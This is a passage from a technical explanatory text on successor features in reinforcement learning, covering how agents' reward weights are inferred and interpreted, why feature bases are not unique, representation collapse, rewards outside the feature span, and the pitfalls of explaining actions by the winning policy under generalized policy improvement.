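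At the junction with $w = (1, -1)$, left is worth 0.5 more than right, and the formula gives a 62% chance of going left. With $w = (10, -10)$, the gap is 5 and the chance is above 99%. Filos and colleagues therefore interpret the direction of $w$ as the agent's goal and the length of $w$ as how greedily the agent pursues it. The formula can't be used to tell whether an agent is careless or the outcome matters little to it.

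Training alternates between two steps. In one, the program adjusts $\psi^k$ and $w^k$ to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Each agent has a single $w^k$ for all times and places, and a penalty pushes weights towards zero. In the other, it infers the features all the agents share by running temporal-difference learning backwards. If the successor features are $(2.8,\ 0.9)$ before a move and $(2, 1)$ after it, and $\gamma = 0.9$, then the features of that move should be $(2.8 - 1.8,\ 0.9 - 0.9) = (1, 0)$, or one coin and no hazard.

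In a grid game with colored coins, the first three learned features responded most strongly to red, green and yellow coins. Filos and colleagues then trained new agents on the inferred rewards. On a scale where 1 is the score of an agent trained on the true reward, the new agents averaged 0.92 at a simulated roundabout, 0.77 in the coin game and 0.35 in FruitBot, a video game about collecting fruit. The FruitBot result is poor, but the best competing method reached only 0.37.

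A high score shows that the inferred reward produces good behavior in that environment, but many other rewards could do the same. Filos and colleagues prove that their method recovers the features only up to shaping terms such as $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which shift values without changing the ranking of actions. A feature that seems to mean "red coin" could therefore include some credit for getting closer to one.

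A reader learns nothing from $w$ when only one agent is observed, because Filos and colleagues then set it to 1 and use the reward itself as the only feature. The weights become informative when several agents with different goals share the same features.

Predicting new choices is a better test of what an agent pursues. At the roundabout, plain imitation predicted slightly over 80% of the other drivers' actions in recordings held back from training, and the inference method alone did about as well. Accuracy rose to about 95% when the program also learned from rewards of its own on a series of tasks, which improved the shared features. All of these tests used the same roundabout, so they don't show how well the inferred preferences would predict driving on another road.

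More recent work starts from named quantities. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a list of human values, learn from demonstrations what each one measures in a given setting, and describe each agent by its weights over the list. They repeat the old warning that many rewards explain the same behavior. In one test case, route choice on a network inspired by Shanghai's roads, correlations between the values make an agent's weights harder to learn. Even with named features, if the fastest road is nearly always the cheapest too, a driver's choices reveal little about whether the driver wanted to save time or money.

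### Agents trained to be easy to tell apart

An agent can also learn features and weights before it has any task. In *Fast Task Inference with Variational Intrinsic Successor Features* (Hansen, Dabney and colleagues, 2019), the program draws a random $w$ of length 1 and gives it to the agent. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to predict $w$ from a state the agent has reached. Its output is the feature vector $\phi(s)$, also of length 1, and the agent's reward is $\phi(s)^\top w$. This reward is highest when the prediction points in the same direction as $w$, so the agent learns to reach states from which the discriminator can predict $w$.

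This is inference from behavior under ideal conditions, because the program has the right answer and rewards the agent for making it easy to find. But $w$ is a code that the agent and the discriminator learned together, so it has no meaning outside this setup.

Regression connects the weight vector $w$ to a real task. Hansen and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games for 250 million steps without showing them the score. Each agent then played up to 50 episodes using random weight vectors, this time with the rewards visible. Fitting $w$ to those rewards gave a mean score of 109.16 across the games, where 100 is human level. Using the random vector from the best episode instead gave a mean of 63.57. The medians were far lower, at 8.99 and 3.45 respectively, so a few games account for most of the mean.

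The fitted weights were therefore useful for choosing actions, at least in some games, but they were not readable. Hansen and colleagues note that a game's reward may not be a weighted sum of the learned features, and that the Atari games are too complex for much analysis of what the agent had learned. They instead examined the features on a 10-by-10 grid, which different weights divided into regions in many ways.

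Later methods scored higher. *Does Zero shot Reinforcement Learning Exist* (2023) compared ten kinds of successor features. Those built from Laplacian eigenfunctions, which are patterns that vary smoothly across an environment, scored nearly as well as agents trained directly on the task's reward, but these features still have no names.

### Weights that change during the task

So far, one $w$ has described the whole task. *VADAR* (Saxena, Goel and colleagues, 2026) instead makes the weights depend on which of a series of subgoals a robot has already completed. Its critic learns a separate value for each subgoal, from a penalty of 1 per step until the robot completes it and a small bonus afterwards. Training then pushes the policy towards actions with a high weighted sum of these values.

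Suppose the task is to open a dishwasher, pick up a plate, put it in and close the door. Under the default rule, the weights are:

| Completed so far | Open | Pick up | Put in | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Open | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Open, pick up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Open, pick up, put in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At the start, the robot is trying to open the door even though opening it has a weight of 0. The robot can't complete the later subgoals without opening the door, so their values already give it a reason to do so. A reader who took the weights as a list of current aims would wrongly conclude that the robot isn't trying to open the door.

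The formula $Q = \psi^\top w$ also fails here, because it holds only if $w$ stays the same at every step. At the start, the weighted sum applies the first row of the table to the entire future, although the weights will change as soon as the door is open. Describing the task requires the whole table. If the robot could complete four subgoals in any order, the table could need 15 rows, one for each possible set of completed subgoals except the full set.

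The choice of weights affected learning. On a simulated task called LoadDishwasher, only the versions that weighted several future subgoals learned to succeed reliably. Weighting the current subgoal alone did no better than the older methods. However, very different weights can lead to similar behavior. On several tasks, a version that kept all the weight on the final subgoal throughout came close to the default, as long as the critic still learned every subgoal's value.

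### Changing the weights to see what happens

Whether $w$ correctly describes the reward the agent was given depends on the environment, not on the agent's behavior. One can check by comparing $\phi^\top w$ with the reward received at each step, or by reading the designer's code.

$w$ counts as the reward the agent has inferred only if it comes from the agent's own estimate. A reader should also check it on rewards outside the data used to fit it. The most informative cases separate features that usually occur together, such as a coin appearing without its usual sound. A large remaining error means that the features don't capture part of the reward.

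Testing whether the agent's behavior pursues what $w$ describes requires an intervention. With each coin worth 1, the successor features predict a tie at the junction when the penalty per hazard is 2. An experimenter can raise the stored penalty from 1 in small steps and leave everything else alone. If the agent switches from left to right at about 2, its choice depends on $w$ in the way the formula describes. If it still goes left at a penalty of 10, the stored vector isn't driving that choice. Multiplying all the weights by 10 should not affect an agent that always takes the highest-valued action, and neither should changing the weight of a feature whose expected total is the same on both branches. The experimenter should also count the hazards the agent actually hits, because new weights can alter its later choices.

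Of the experiments above, the closest to this is a transfer test by Filos and colleagues. Their agent had learned the coin game and then faced new combinations of good and bad colors. On three of the four combinations, it averaged 0.2, 0.2 and −0.4 before seeing any reward from the new task. After one episode, it scored the maximum of 1 on all four. Filos and colleagues explain that the agent only had to fit a new $w$ by regression. This is good evidence that $w$ steered the agent, though the evidence would be stronger if a deliberately wrong $w$ had led to the matching mistakes.

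The football study can't provide such evidence, because new weights rerank the moves on an analyst's screen and no player responds. The robots' final policy can't either, because it never receives the weights, and changing them after training would have no effect.

In another test by Saxena and colleagues, the weighted values did choose the actions. A fixed policy, trained only to imitate demonstrations, proposed four short action sequences, and the critic picked the one with the highest weighted value. Success rose from 23% to 55% on a tea-arranging task and from 32% to 77% on hanging up a tool. A critic trained only on the final goal reached 23% and 44%. In this setup, changing a weight could directly change the robot's next move, but the test compared two critics, so it doesn't show how the robot would respond to different weights.

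## Why the same values can be split in many ways, and what the features leave out

The weights can change without any effect on the agent. Counting hazards in damage points instead of hits divides their weight by 30, and mixing features together can even reverse the sign of a weight.

At the junction, the reward weights are $(1, -1)$, and the successor features are $(3, 1)$ for left and $(2, 0.5)$ for right. If a designer replaces the first feature, coins, with a net score of coins minus 2 × hazards, and keeps hazards as the second feature, then coins equal the net score plus 2 × hazards. The reward, which is coins minus hazards, therefore equals the net score plus hazards, so the new weights are $(1, 1)$.

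| | Coins and hazards | Net score and hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weights | $(1, -1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Successor features of left | $(3, 1)$ | $(1, 1)$ |
| Successor features of right | $(2, 0.5)$ | $(1, 0.5)$ |
| Value of left | $3 - 1 = 2$ | $1 + 1 = 2$ |
| Value of right | $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ | $1 + 0.5 = 1.5$ |

The agent goes left in both columns, but the explanations conflict. In the first column, it goes left because one extra coin outweighs half a hazard. In the second, the branches tie on net score, and it goes left because that branch has more hazards. The products of weight and expected total also differ between the columns, although they did not change when the units did.

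Both columns are correct. A weight is the value of one more unit of its feature when every other feature stays the same. If the net score stays the same, an extra hazard must come with two extra coins, and together they are worth $2 - 1 = 1$. The weight of the hazard feature therefore depends on which other features are in the list, even though the feature itself is the same in both columns.

### The general argument

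With $d$ features, any such mixing is a multiplication by an invertible $d \times d$ matrix $A$:

$$\phi' = A\phi, \qquad \psi' = A\psi, \qquad w' = (A^{-1})^\top w$$

The new $\psi'$ really is the expected discounted total of the new features, because $A$ is constant and comes out of the sum and the average. The value doesn't change:

$$\psi'^\top w' = \psi^\top A^\top (A^{-1})^\top w = \psi^\top w$$

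The same cancellation leaves the reward $\phi^\top w$ unchanged. Every action keeps its value, so an agent that picks the highest-valued action behaves the same way. In the example, $A$ has rows $(1, -2)$ and $(0, 1)$.

Ollivier (2025), in *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?*, notes that the values and policies that successor features produce depend only on the features' span, the set of rewards that weighted sums of the features can express. Since different mixtures of the features with the same span give the same values and policies, he picks whichever mixture makes his proofs easiest.

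A reader can sometimes undo the mixing. If a named signal is a weighted sum of the features, $c = u^\top\phi$, then its expected discounted total is $u^\top\psi$. In the right-hand column, coins are the net score plus 2 × hazards, so the expected coins are $1 + 2 \times 1 = 3$, as in the left-hand column. This works for any signal in the span of the features, but the predictions must be accurate in every direction of $\psi$, which an accurate value doesn't guarantee.

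### What narrows the choice

If a designer fixes the features and their units in advance, $A$ must be the identity. The successor representation comes close to this, since each feature marks one state and the designer can only reorder the states.

Learned features need some other constraint. A common one is orthonormality, which requires each feature to have an average square of 1 over the data and any two features to have an average product of 0. Only rotations and reflections preserve orthonormality. Suppose coins and hazards are orthonormal features with weights $(1, -1)$. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives the features $(\text{coins} - \text{hazards})/\sqrt{2}$ and $(\text{coins} + \text{hazards})/\sqrt{2}$, which are also orthonormal. The weights become $(\sqrt{2}, 0)$, so an agent that trades off two things appears to have a single concern.

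Orthonormality does help a reader in one way, because each weight becomes the average product of the reward and that one feature, so adding another orthonormal feature doesn't change it. Côté-Gauthier, Precup and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *Grid Cells as Spectral Successor Features*, narrow the choice further by using eigenvectors of a transition matrix. Only the sign of each feature is then arbitrary, unless two eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, in which case the pair can also be rotated. One of their agents rebuilds its features every 1,000 steps and has to realign the signs each time.

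Another constraint is sparsity, which means that only a few features are active at any moment. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expect sparsity to make it easier to see which features drive an agent's decisions. If coins and hazards turn up at different times, sparsity favors using them as the two features over using the net score and hazards, because a hazard would activate both features in the second pair. But if every hazard guards a coin, "unguarded coins" and "guarded coins" are the sparser pair, with weights of 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1. A person can still name these features, but the hazard penalty no longer appears as a separate number. Sparsity also leaves the order of the features free, as well as their scale unless something else fixes it.

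The last option is to use the rewards of known tasks as features. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2018) starts from a set of base tasks whose rewards are weighted sums of some unknown features. If there are enough independent tasks, each feature is also a weighted sum of those rewards. Any reward that the features can express is therefore a weighted sum of the base tasks' rewards, so the designer doesn't need to find the original features.

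Each component of $\psi$ is then an ordinary action value, the return that a policy would earn on one base task. For example, a lenient task might have weights $(1, -1)$ on coins and hazards, and a strict one $(1, -3)$. The left branch has successor features $(2, 0)$, its values under the two tasks, and the right branch has $(1.5, 0.5)$. A new task with a penalty of 2 per hazard is the average of the two base tasks, so both branches have a value of 1. Each component has a clear name, but it is again a single total that doesn't show how many coins and hazards went into it.

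Base tasks also don't make the weights unique if one task's reward can be made by combining the others. In one experiment, Barreto and colleagues used four base tasks in a room with four types of object. One task rewarded the first type, one the second, one the third and fourth together, and one the first and second together. The fourth task's reward is the sum of the first two, so the weights $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 0, 1)$ describe the same reward.

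The choice of tasks also matters because it can affect which policies the agent learns. Reversing the sign of every base reward is a change of basis that leaves the span intact. But Barreto and colleagues point out that if all the base tasks give only penalties, standing still is the best policy for each of them, and an agent that has learned only to stand still has learned little that helps on a task with positive rewards. A change of basis is harmless when the policies stay fixed, but it can matter a great deal when the features determine which policies the agent trains.

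### Learning features, and collapse

A deep agent that sees only pixels usually has to learn $\phi$ with a neural network. One way is reward prediction, in which the network learns features and a weight vector for each of several tasks so that $\phi^\top w_i$ matches the reward of task $i$. Another is reconstruction, in which a second network, the decoder, learns to rebuild the image from $\phi$. The agent can also learn $\phi$ and $\psi$ together, from the temporal-difference error that normally trains $\psi$ alone:

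$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\,\phi(s') + \gamma\,\psi(s',a') - \psi(s,a)\,\right\|^2$$

None of these methods favors components that a person can name. Mixing the features with an invertible matrix $A$ and adjusting the task weights to match leaves the reward predictions identical. A decoder that first multiplies its input by $A^{-1}$ rebuilds the image as well as before. In the joint loss, $A$ multiplies the error, so a solution with zero error still has zero error. The network's architecture or the training algorithm may favor some mixtures, but no term in the loss compares a component with a human category. Echchahed and Castro describe an ideal, disentanglement, in which changing one factor of a scene affects only one part of the representation. That would help, but someone would still have to work out which factor each part represents.

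A worse problem with the joint loss is representation collapse, in which the loss reaches zero although the features don't distinguish between states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, suppose the network outputs $\phi = (1, 1)$ and $\psi = (10, 10)$ for every image and every action. The error is $1 + 0.9 \times 10 - 10 = 0$ in both components, so the loss is zero. The prediction is also correct, because a feature that is always 1 has a discounted total of 10. But the features are the same in every state, and every action has the same value. Chua, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* that any constant $\phi$ and $\psi$ with $\phi = (1-\gamma)\psi$ make the loss zero. They also observed collapse in a two-room grid, where the successor features of different inputs came to point in almost the same direction.

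Training features to predict rewards doesn't reliably keep them from collapsing to zero. If nearly every step has a reward of 0, features of zero give nearly perfect predictions, and Chua and colleagues cite earlier work in which training pushed the features towards zero for this reason. Barreto and colleagues had a different problem in 2018. Learning $\phi$ and $\psi$ together was unstable, because the targets for $\psi$ depend on $\phi$, while $\psi$ determines the actions that produce the data for $\phi$. Using observed rewards as features removed this circular dependence, since the agent no longer had to base one approximation on another.

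### Simple Successor Features

Chua and colleagues avoid collapse by changing what each loss trains. An encoder network turns the image into a vector, which the program scales to length 1 and uses as $\phi$. A second network takes the encoder's output together with $w$ and produces $\psi$ for each action. There are two losses:

$$L_w = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r - \phi(s')^\top w\right)^2, \qquad L_\psi = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \psi(s',a',w)^\top w - \psi(s,a,w)^\top w\right)^2$$

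The first loss trains only $w$ and treats $\phi$ as a constant, so it can't push the features towards zero. The second loss trains $\psi$ and the encoder. A constant output no longer gives zero loss, because the target includes actual rewards. In the three-square corridor, the network must output 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for moving down, which a single constant can't match.

*Simplified Temporal Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2023) fits this account. It describes an agent that predicts its own next encoding. The encoder collapsed when the researchers trained it separately from the reward function, but not when they trained the two together. In both methods, the encoder avoids collapse when reward information reaches it during training.

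Chua and colleagues tested their method on grid mazes, three-dimensional rooms and simulated running, with five runs per experiment. It learned from pixels as well as or better than the alternatives. In a version of the rooms where random moves sometimes replaced the agent's own, it kept learning when this happened 30% of the time or more, while the other successor-feature methods failed on the second task.

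The second loss has a serious drawback for a reader, though. It compares two values, each a single number, and its gradient with respect to $\psi$ is a multiple of $w$. If $w = (1, -1)$, then $(3, 1)$, $(5, 3)$ and $(102, 100)$ all give a value of 2, and the loss does not distinguish between them. Chua and colleagues argue that their method learns true successor features, but they prove only that the gradient matches the usual one along $w$. In other directions, the network's output might be close to the true totals, but this loss does not ensure it.

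Other agents share this drawback. *Does Zero shot Reinforcement Learning Exist*, which compared ten kinds of features, trained only the product of $\psi$ and the task's weights, because the policy needs nothing else, and found that this improved performance. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) still recommends it. In agents trained this way, $u^\top\psi$ can give the wrong expected coins even when coins are in the span of the features and every value is correct.

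Chua and colleagues tested what their $\psi$ contains by training a nonlinear decoder to recover the successor representation from it in a small maze. The errors were low whether the agent saw the maze from its own viewpoint or from above. Methods that used random features or reconstruction did poorly with the view from above, where a move changes few pixels. Their $\psi$ therefore contains information about future visits, but a nonlinear decoder can extract that information from almost any encoding, including one in which no component is an expected total of anything.

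A later test raises doubts about how long any label would stay accurate. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues ran the method on a 12-by-12 grid where the goal moved every 250,000 steps. The method lost most of its return at each move, which they attribute to the network having to reorganize its features and value estimates at once. Their own agents, whose features do not depend on the goal, stayed close to the maximum return. The researchers warn that the comparison is unequal, because one of their agents started with a full description of the maze and the other received its exact position instead of pixels. Still, if the features reorganize when the goal moves, someone who labeled a component on the first task has to check the label again on the second.

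### Rewards outside the span

So far the features could express the reward exactly. When they can't, the reward splits into a part inside the span and a residual $e$, and the value splits in the same way:

$$r = \phi^\top w + e, \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w + \mathbb{E}^\pi\left[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k e_{t+k+1} \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

Suppose that the designers set a reward of +1 for each coin, −1 for each hazard and −1 each time the agent tramples a flower bed. No feature measures trampling. In the agent's past data, a quarter of the coins lay in flower beds, and the agent trampled flowers only when picking up those coins. Picking up a coin therefore brought a total reward of 1 three times out of four and 0 otherwise, so regression gives coins a weight of 0.75. The residual is −0.75 for a coin in a flower bed and +0.25 for any other coin. At the junction, all the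 coins on the left are in flower beds and none of those on the right are.

| | Expected coins and hazards | Value from the features | Value of the residual | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | $(3, 1)$ | $2.25 - 1 = 1.25$ | $-0.75 \times 3 = -2.25$ | $-1$ |
| Right | $(2, 0.5)$ | $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$ | $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$ | $1.5$ |

The agent goes left even though right is better by 2.5 and its forecasts of coins and hazards are exact. The missing feature also distorts the weight on coins, so a reader who sees a weight of 0.75 would conclude that the designers award 0.75 points per coin, which they never do.

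Fitting the reward as closely as the features allow is a reasonable strategy on average. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) shows that, for given features and rewards drawn at random from a bell-curve distribution, an agent does best by following the optimal policy for the fitted reward. But a strategy that is best on average can still do badly when the reward depends on something the features leave out, such as flower beds.

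Barreto and colleagues bound the damage for one particular reward. Take a reward in the span that approximates the true one, and let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the two on any step, which is the residual at its worst. Let $d$ be the largest difference between the approximate reward and the nearest reward for which the agent has stored a policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error in the agent's estimates of what its stored policies are worth under the approximate reward. If the agent uses generalized policy improvement, its shortfall from the best possible value has a limit that holds for every state and action:

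$$Q^*(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,a) \le \frac{2\,(\delta + d + \varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 20 times the sum of the three terms. A residual of 0.75 therefore allows a shortfall of up to 15 at a junction where the true values differ by only 2.5. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.5, the three terms must sum to at most 0.025 per step.

The loss in performance can be smaller than the bound allows. The four overlapping base tasks described above can only express rewards in which the third and fourth types of object count equally. Barreto and colleagues tested the agent on tasks where the two types had different rewards, and performance dropped in some cases but was generally not much worse. The mismatch affects the readout more. If a task gave a reward of 1 for the third type and −1 for the fourth, and the agent met both equally often, regression would give the pair a weight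 of 0, making the agent look indifferent to the two types of object that matter most.

Residuals of the same size can affect an agent's decisions differently. A residual of 0.3 on every step of an endless task adds 3 to the value of every action at $\gamma = 0.9$, so it changes no decision. Ollivier proves a related result for random rewards. In an environment with 100 state-action pairs, any 10 independent features leave, on average, 90% of the squared reward unexplained, yet some sets of features lead to much better behavior than others.

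Ollivier also works out which features give the highest average return when the agent stays close to a reference policy. With $\gamma$ near 1 in a deterministic environment, these features capture slow, large-scale variation in reward. He gives no algorithm for learning them. An agent that had them would do well on average but would represent a single dangerous square poorly, because a penalty on one square is a very local change in reward.

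Comparing $\phi^\top w$ with the observed reward reveals that the features omit flower beds, because the reward includes a penalty for them, but it can't reveal effects that the reward ignores. Suppose the agent also breaks a vase on the left branch, and the reward has no term for vases. The broken vase adds nothing to the residual, and the successor features don't include it. To forecast broken vases, somebody has to add a vase feature with a weight of 0 and train its prediction separately, because a loss on the value alone never corrects a component whose weight is zero.

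## Generalized policy improvement, and explaining an action by the policy that wins

The four-room agent compared the forecasts of all its stored policies and took the action with the highest value under any of them. This rule, generalized policy improvement, also suggests explaining an action by naming the base policy (one of the stored policies) whose forecast was highest. An explanation such as "It turned right because avoiding hazards looked best" is easier to take in than a table of expected totals, but also easier to misread.

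### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose the agent has stored policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and has an estimate $\tilde{Q}^{\pi_i}$ of what each is worth on the current task. It picks

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \tilde{Q}^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

Barreto and colleagues prove that if no estimate is off by more than $\epsilon$, the resulting policy satisfies

$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a) - \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

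for every state and action. With exact estimates, the agent does at least as well as the best of its base policies, wherever it starts.

The proof is easiest to follow when $\epsilon = 0$. Let $Q_{\max}(s,a)$ be the highest value of action $a$ in state $s$ under any base policy. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ and then, in the next state, receives a final reward equal to the highest $Q_{\max}$ of any action there. Its expected discounted return is at least as high as if it had followed any one base policy after $a$, because that policy's next action is among those considered. The return is therefore at least $Q_{\max}(s,a)$. By the same argument, the return can't fall if we replace the final reward with a step of the new policy, which takes the action with the highest $Q_{\max}$, followed by a later final reward. As we repeat this, discounting shrinks the final reward toward zero and the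 return approaches the new policy's true value, which must therefore be at least $Q_{\max}(s,a)$.

When the estimates contain errors, each replacement can lose up to $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$, and the discounted losses total at most $(1+\gamma)\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Going from the estimated maximum at the start to the true one can add another $\epsilon$ to the loss, which gives the $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in the theorem. At $\gamma = 0.9$, errors of 0.1 weaken the guarantee by 2.

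A second theorem compares the agent with the best possible policy for the new task. If the base policies are optimal for tasks with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) \ge Q^*(s,a) - \frac{2\,(D\,\phi_{\max} + \epsilon)}{1-\gamma}$$

where $D$ is the distance from the new task's weights $w$ to the nearest of $w_1, \dots, w_n$, and $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of the feature vector on any step. (The bound for rewards outside the span extends this one.) The reasoning is that if the rewards of two tasks differ by at most $\delta$ per step, the best policy for one task loses at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ on the other, and $\delta$ is at most $\phi_{\max}$ times the distance between the weights. An agent should therefore do well on a task that resembles one it has already solved.

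The bound is loose, though. If an agent can meet at most one coin and one hazard per step, $\phi_{\max}$ is about 1.41. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound then allows a shortfall of about 28 when the distance between the weights is 1. That distance also depends on the units of the features, so measuring hazards in damage points can change which known task is nearest.

### Two policies at the junction

Suppose the agent at the junction has two base policies. It learned "collect" on a task with a reward of 1 per coin and 0 per hazard, and "avoid" on a task with a reward of −1 per hazard and 0 per coin. The successor features used for the junction so far are those of "collect".

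| Base policy | $\psi$ of left | $\psi$ of right | Values with $w = (1,-1)$ | Values with $w = (1,-3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | $(3, 1)$ | $(2, 0.5)$ | left 2, right 1.5 | left 0, right 0.5 |
| Avoid | $(1, 0.5)$ | $(1, 0)$ | left 0.5, right 1 | left −0.5, right 1 |

With a penalty of 1 per hazard, the highest value is 2, so "collect" wins and the agent goes left. With a penalty of 3, the highest value is 1, so "avoid" wins and the agent goes right. The explanation of the second choice would be "right, because avoiding from here on is worth 1".

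One strength of this explanation is that the number in it decided the agent's choice, unlike a separate critic's estimate. Another is that we can test it by putting the agent at the junction, turning it right, making it follow "avoid" from there, and averaging the discounted rewards over many runs.

But this wording makes the 1 sound like a reward for caution, when it comes entirely from a coin that happens to lie on the policy's route. "Avoid" expects no hazards on the right, so hazards contribute nothing to its value there. The policy is named after the task on which the agent learned it, and that task ignored coins. "Right, because the policy trained to avoid hazards would pick up one coin and hit nothing" is longer but accurate.

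The turn doesn't depend on "avoid" either. If an experimenter deletes that policy, the agent is left with the forecasts for "collect", which are worth 0 on the left and 0.5 on the right, so it still goes right. In this example, "avoid" never affects the first move. The penalty explains the turn, because the agent switches from left to right at a hazard penalty of 2 whether or not "avoid" is stored. Storing "avoid" only raises the return that the theorem guarantees on the right from 0.5 to 1.

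### Winning without being followed

"From here on" is the most misleading part of the explanation, because the agent compares its policies again at every step.

Suppose a guard stands on the right-hand road half the time, and the agent can see whether he is there only after it has turned. "Collect" picks up two coins either way but runs into the guard if he is there, which gives the $(2, 0.5)$ in the table. "Avoid" picks up one coin and never runs into him. The penalty for running into him is 3. If the agent turns and sees no guard, "collect" is worth 2 and "avoid" is worth 1, so it switches to "collect". If it sees the guard, "collect" is worth $2 - 3 = -1$, so it stays with "avoid". Ignoring one step of discounting, turning right is therefore worth $(2 + 1)/2 = 1.5$ to the agent, with expected totals of $(1.5, 0)$. The explanation gave a value of 1 and a forecast of $(1, 0)$, and half the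 time the agent dropped the policy named in the explanation one step later.

The theorem allows this, since 1.5 is at least 1. Barreto and colleagues point out that the maximum over the base policies is in general not the value function of any policy. In the guard example, a policy worth 2 without the guard and 1 with him must be worth 1.5 before the turn, but the maximum there is 1. *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition* (Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) adds to the theorem that if the new policy's value equals the maximum in every state and for every action, the new policy is optimal. So even with exact forecasts, unless the agent is already optimal for the task, the number in the explanation is lower than the agent's own expected return for some state and action.

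Thakoor and colleagues also widen the comparison to include policies that follow one base policy, switch to another after a random number of steps, and so on. A learned model of where each base policy leads is enough to evaluate these combinations without further training. A winner such as "avoid, then collect" might describe the agent's plans better than either name alone. But the agent generally never carries out any of these combinations; it only evaluates them to choose an action, and chooses again at each step.

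The winning policy might not itself choose the action it is supposed to explain. Alver and Precup note that the chosen action may differ from what every base policy would do in that state. Suppose there is a third road straight ahead, and the expected features of taking it are $(2.9, 0.2)$ if the agent then follows "collect" and $(1, 0.1)$ if it then follows "avoid". "Collect" itself would go left for 3 coins, and "avoid" would go right for no hazards. With a penalty of 3 per hazard, going straight and then collecting is worth $2.9 - 0.6 = 2.3$, more than any other option. The agent therefore goes straight "because collecting is worth 2.3", although "collect" would have gone left.

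Estimation errors make the winning policy's name even less reliable as an explanation. Barreto and colleagues warn that an overestimated policy may determine the action. Suppose the penalty is 1 and the agent wrongly expects 2.1 coins from "avoid" on the right instead of 1. The agent then turns right, because 2.1 is more than the 2 for going left. Underestimating the same total by as much would have changed nothing. The problem gets worse as the set of policies grows. If ten policies are all truly worth 1 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest estimate averages about 1.77. In the four-room experiments, Barreto and colleagues had the agent keep updating the $\psi$ of whichever policy won, so that an overestimate would not last.

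### Margins and counts

Several of these problems become visible if the explanation also includes two margins and the action the agent would choose without the winning policy. The action margin is the gap between the chosen action's highest value under any policy and the best rejected action's highest value. The policy margin is the gap between the winning policy's value for the chosen action and the runner-up's.

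| Penalty per hazard | Winner and action | Action margin | Policy margin | Action without the winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect, left | $2 - 1.5 = 0.5$ | $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$ | Right |
| 2.1 | Avoid, right | $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$ | $1 - 0.95 = 0.05$ | Right |
| 3 | Avoid, right | $1 - 0 = 1$ | $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ | Right |

The action depends on the policy named in the explanation only in the first row. In the second row, "avoid" beats "collect" by 0.05, and a slightly different training run could easily have reversed their order without changing the turn. If the estimates can be off by 0.1, errors could change the action unless the action margin exceeds 0.2, so the turn in the second row is also in doubt.

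A reader should also ask how often the winning policy changed over a whole episode, how many steps passed before the agent first did something the winner would not have done, and how many policies were compared. The reader also needs the winning policy's expected totals, the weights it was trained on, and a record of how its past forecasts compared with what happened when the agent followed it.

### Where the base policies come from

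An explanation can name only policies that a person or program has added to the set. By the end of the four-room experiment, the agent was choosing among roughly 250 policies, each named only by three random rewards. Barreto and colleagues suggest keeping a new policy only if its weights are far enough from those of every stored policy. That would reduce the number of policies but wouldn't make their names any clearer.

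Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features*, choose the training tasks systematically. Their algorithm begins with tasks in which only one feature counts. At the junction, these tasks would produce the policies "collect" and "avoid". "Collect" is worth $3 - p$ at a penalty of $p$ per hazard and "avoid" is worth 1, so the two tie at $p = 2$. The algorithm next trains at a corner, a point where the best stored policy changes. The best achievable value is a convex function of the weights, while the best stored value is linear between corners, so the gap is greatest at a corner or at an extreme task. If there are several corners, the algorithm starts with the one where an optimistic estimate leaves the most room for improvement.

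Suppose training at $p = 2$ produces the long route past the hazards on the left, with totals of $(2.5, 0.2)$. This "detour" policy is worth 2.1 at $p = 2$, while the others are each worth 1. It ties with "collect" at $p = 0.625$ and with "avoid" at $p = 7.5$, so the algorithm tries these two values next. It stops when no corner yields an improvement. The result is a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every allowed weighting of the features.

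Adding "detour" also changes the choice at a penalty of 3. The detour has a value of 1.9, compared with 1 for avoiding, so the agent goes left. The old explanation was correct for an agent that had two policies stored, and "best" in such an explanation always means best among the stored policies.

With a complete set, the agent could pick the best policy at the start and follow it to the end without losing any reward. Naming that policy would then describe everything the agent did. Committing to one policy can lose reward if the set is incomplete. On a simulated robot arm with four targets, Alegre and colleagues found that, until their algorithm had run five rounds, comparing policies at every step did significantly better than committing to one.

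Deep Sea Treasure is a grid game in which an agent steers a submarine and must weigh the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. After three rounds, the agent had an incomplete set of three base policies, but by comparing them at each step it could reproduce the expected totals of every policy in the complete set. However, for many tasks the agent's totals matched none of the three policies that an explanation based on the winning policy could name.

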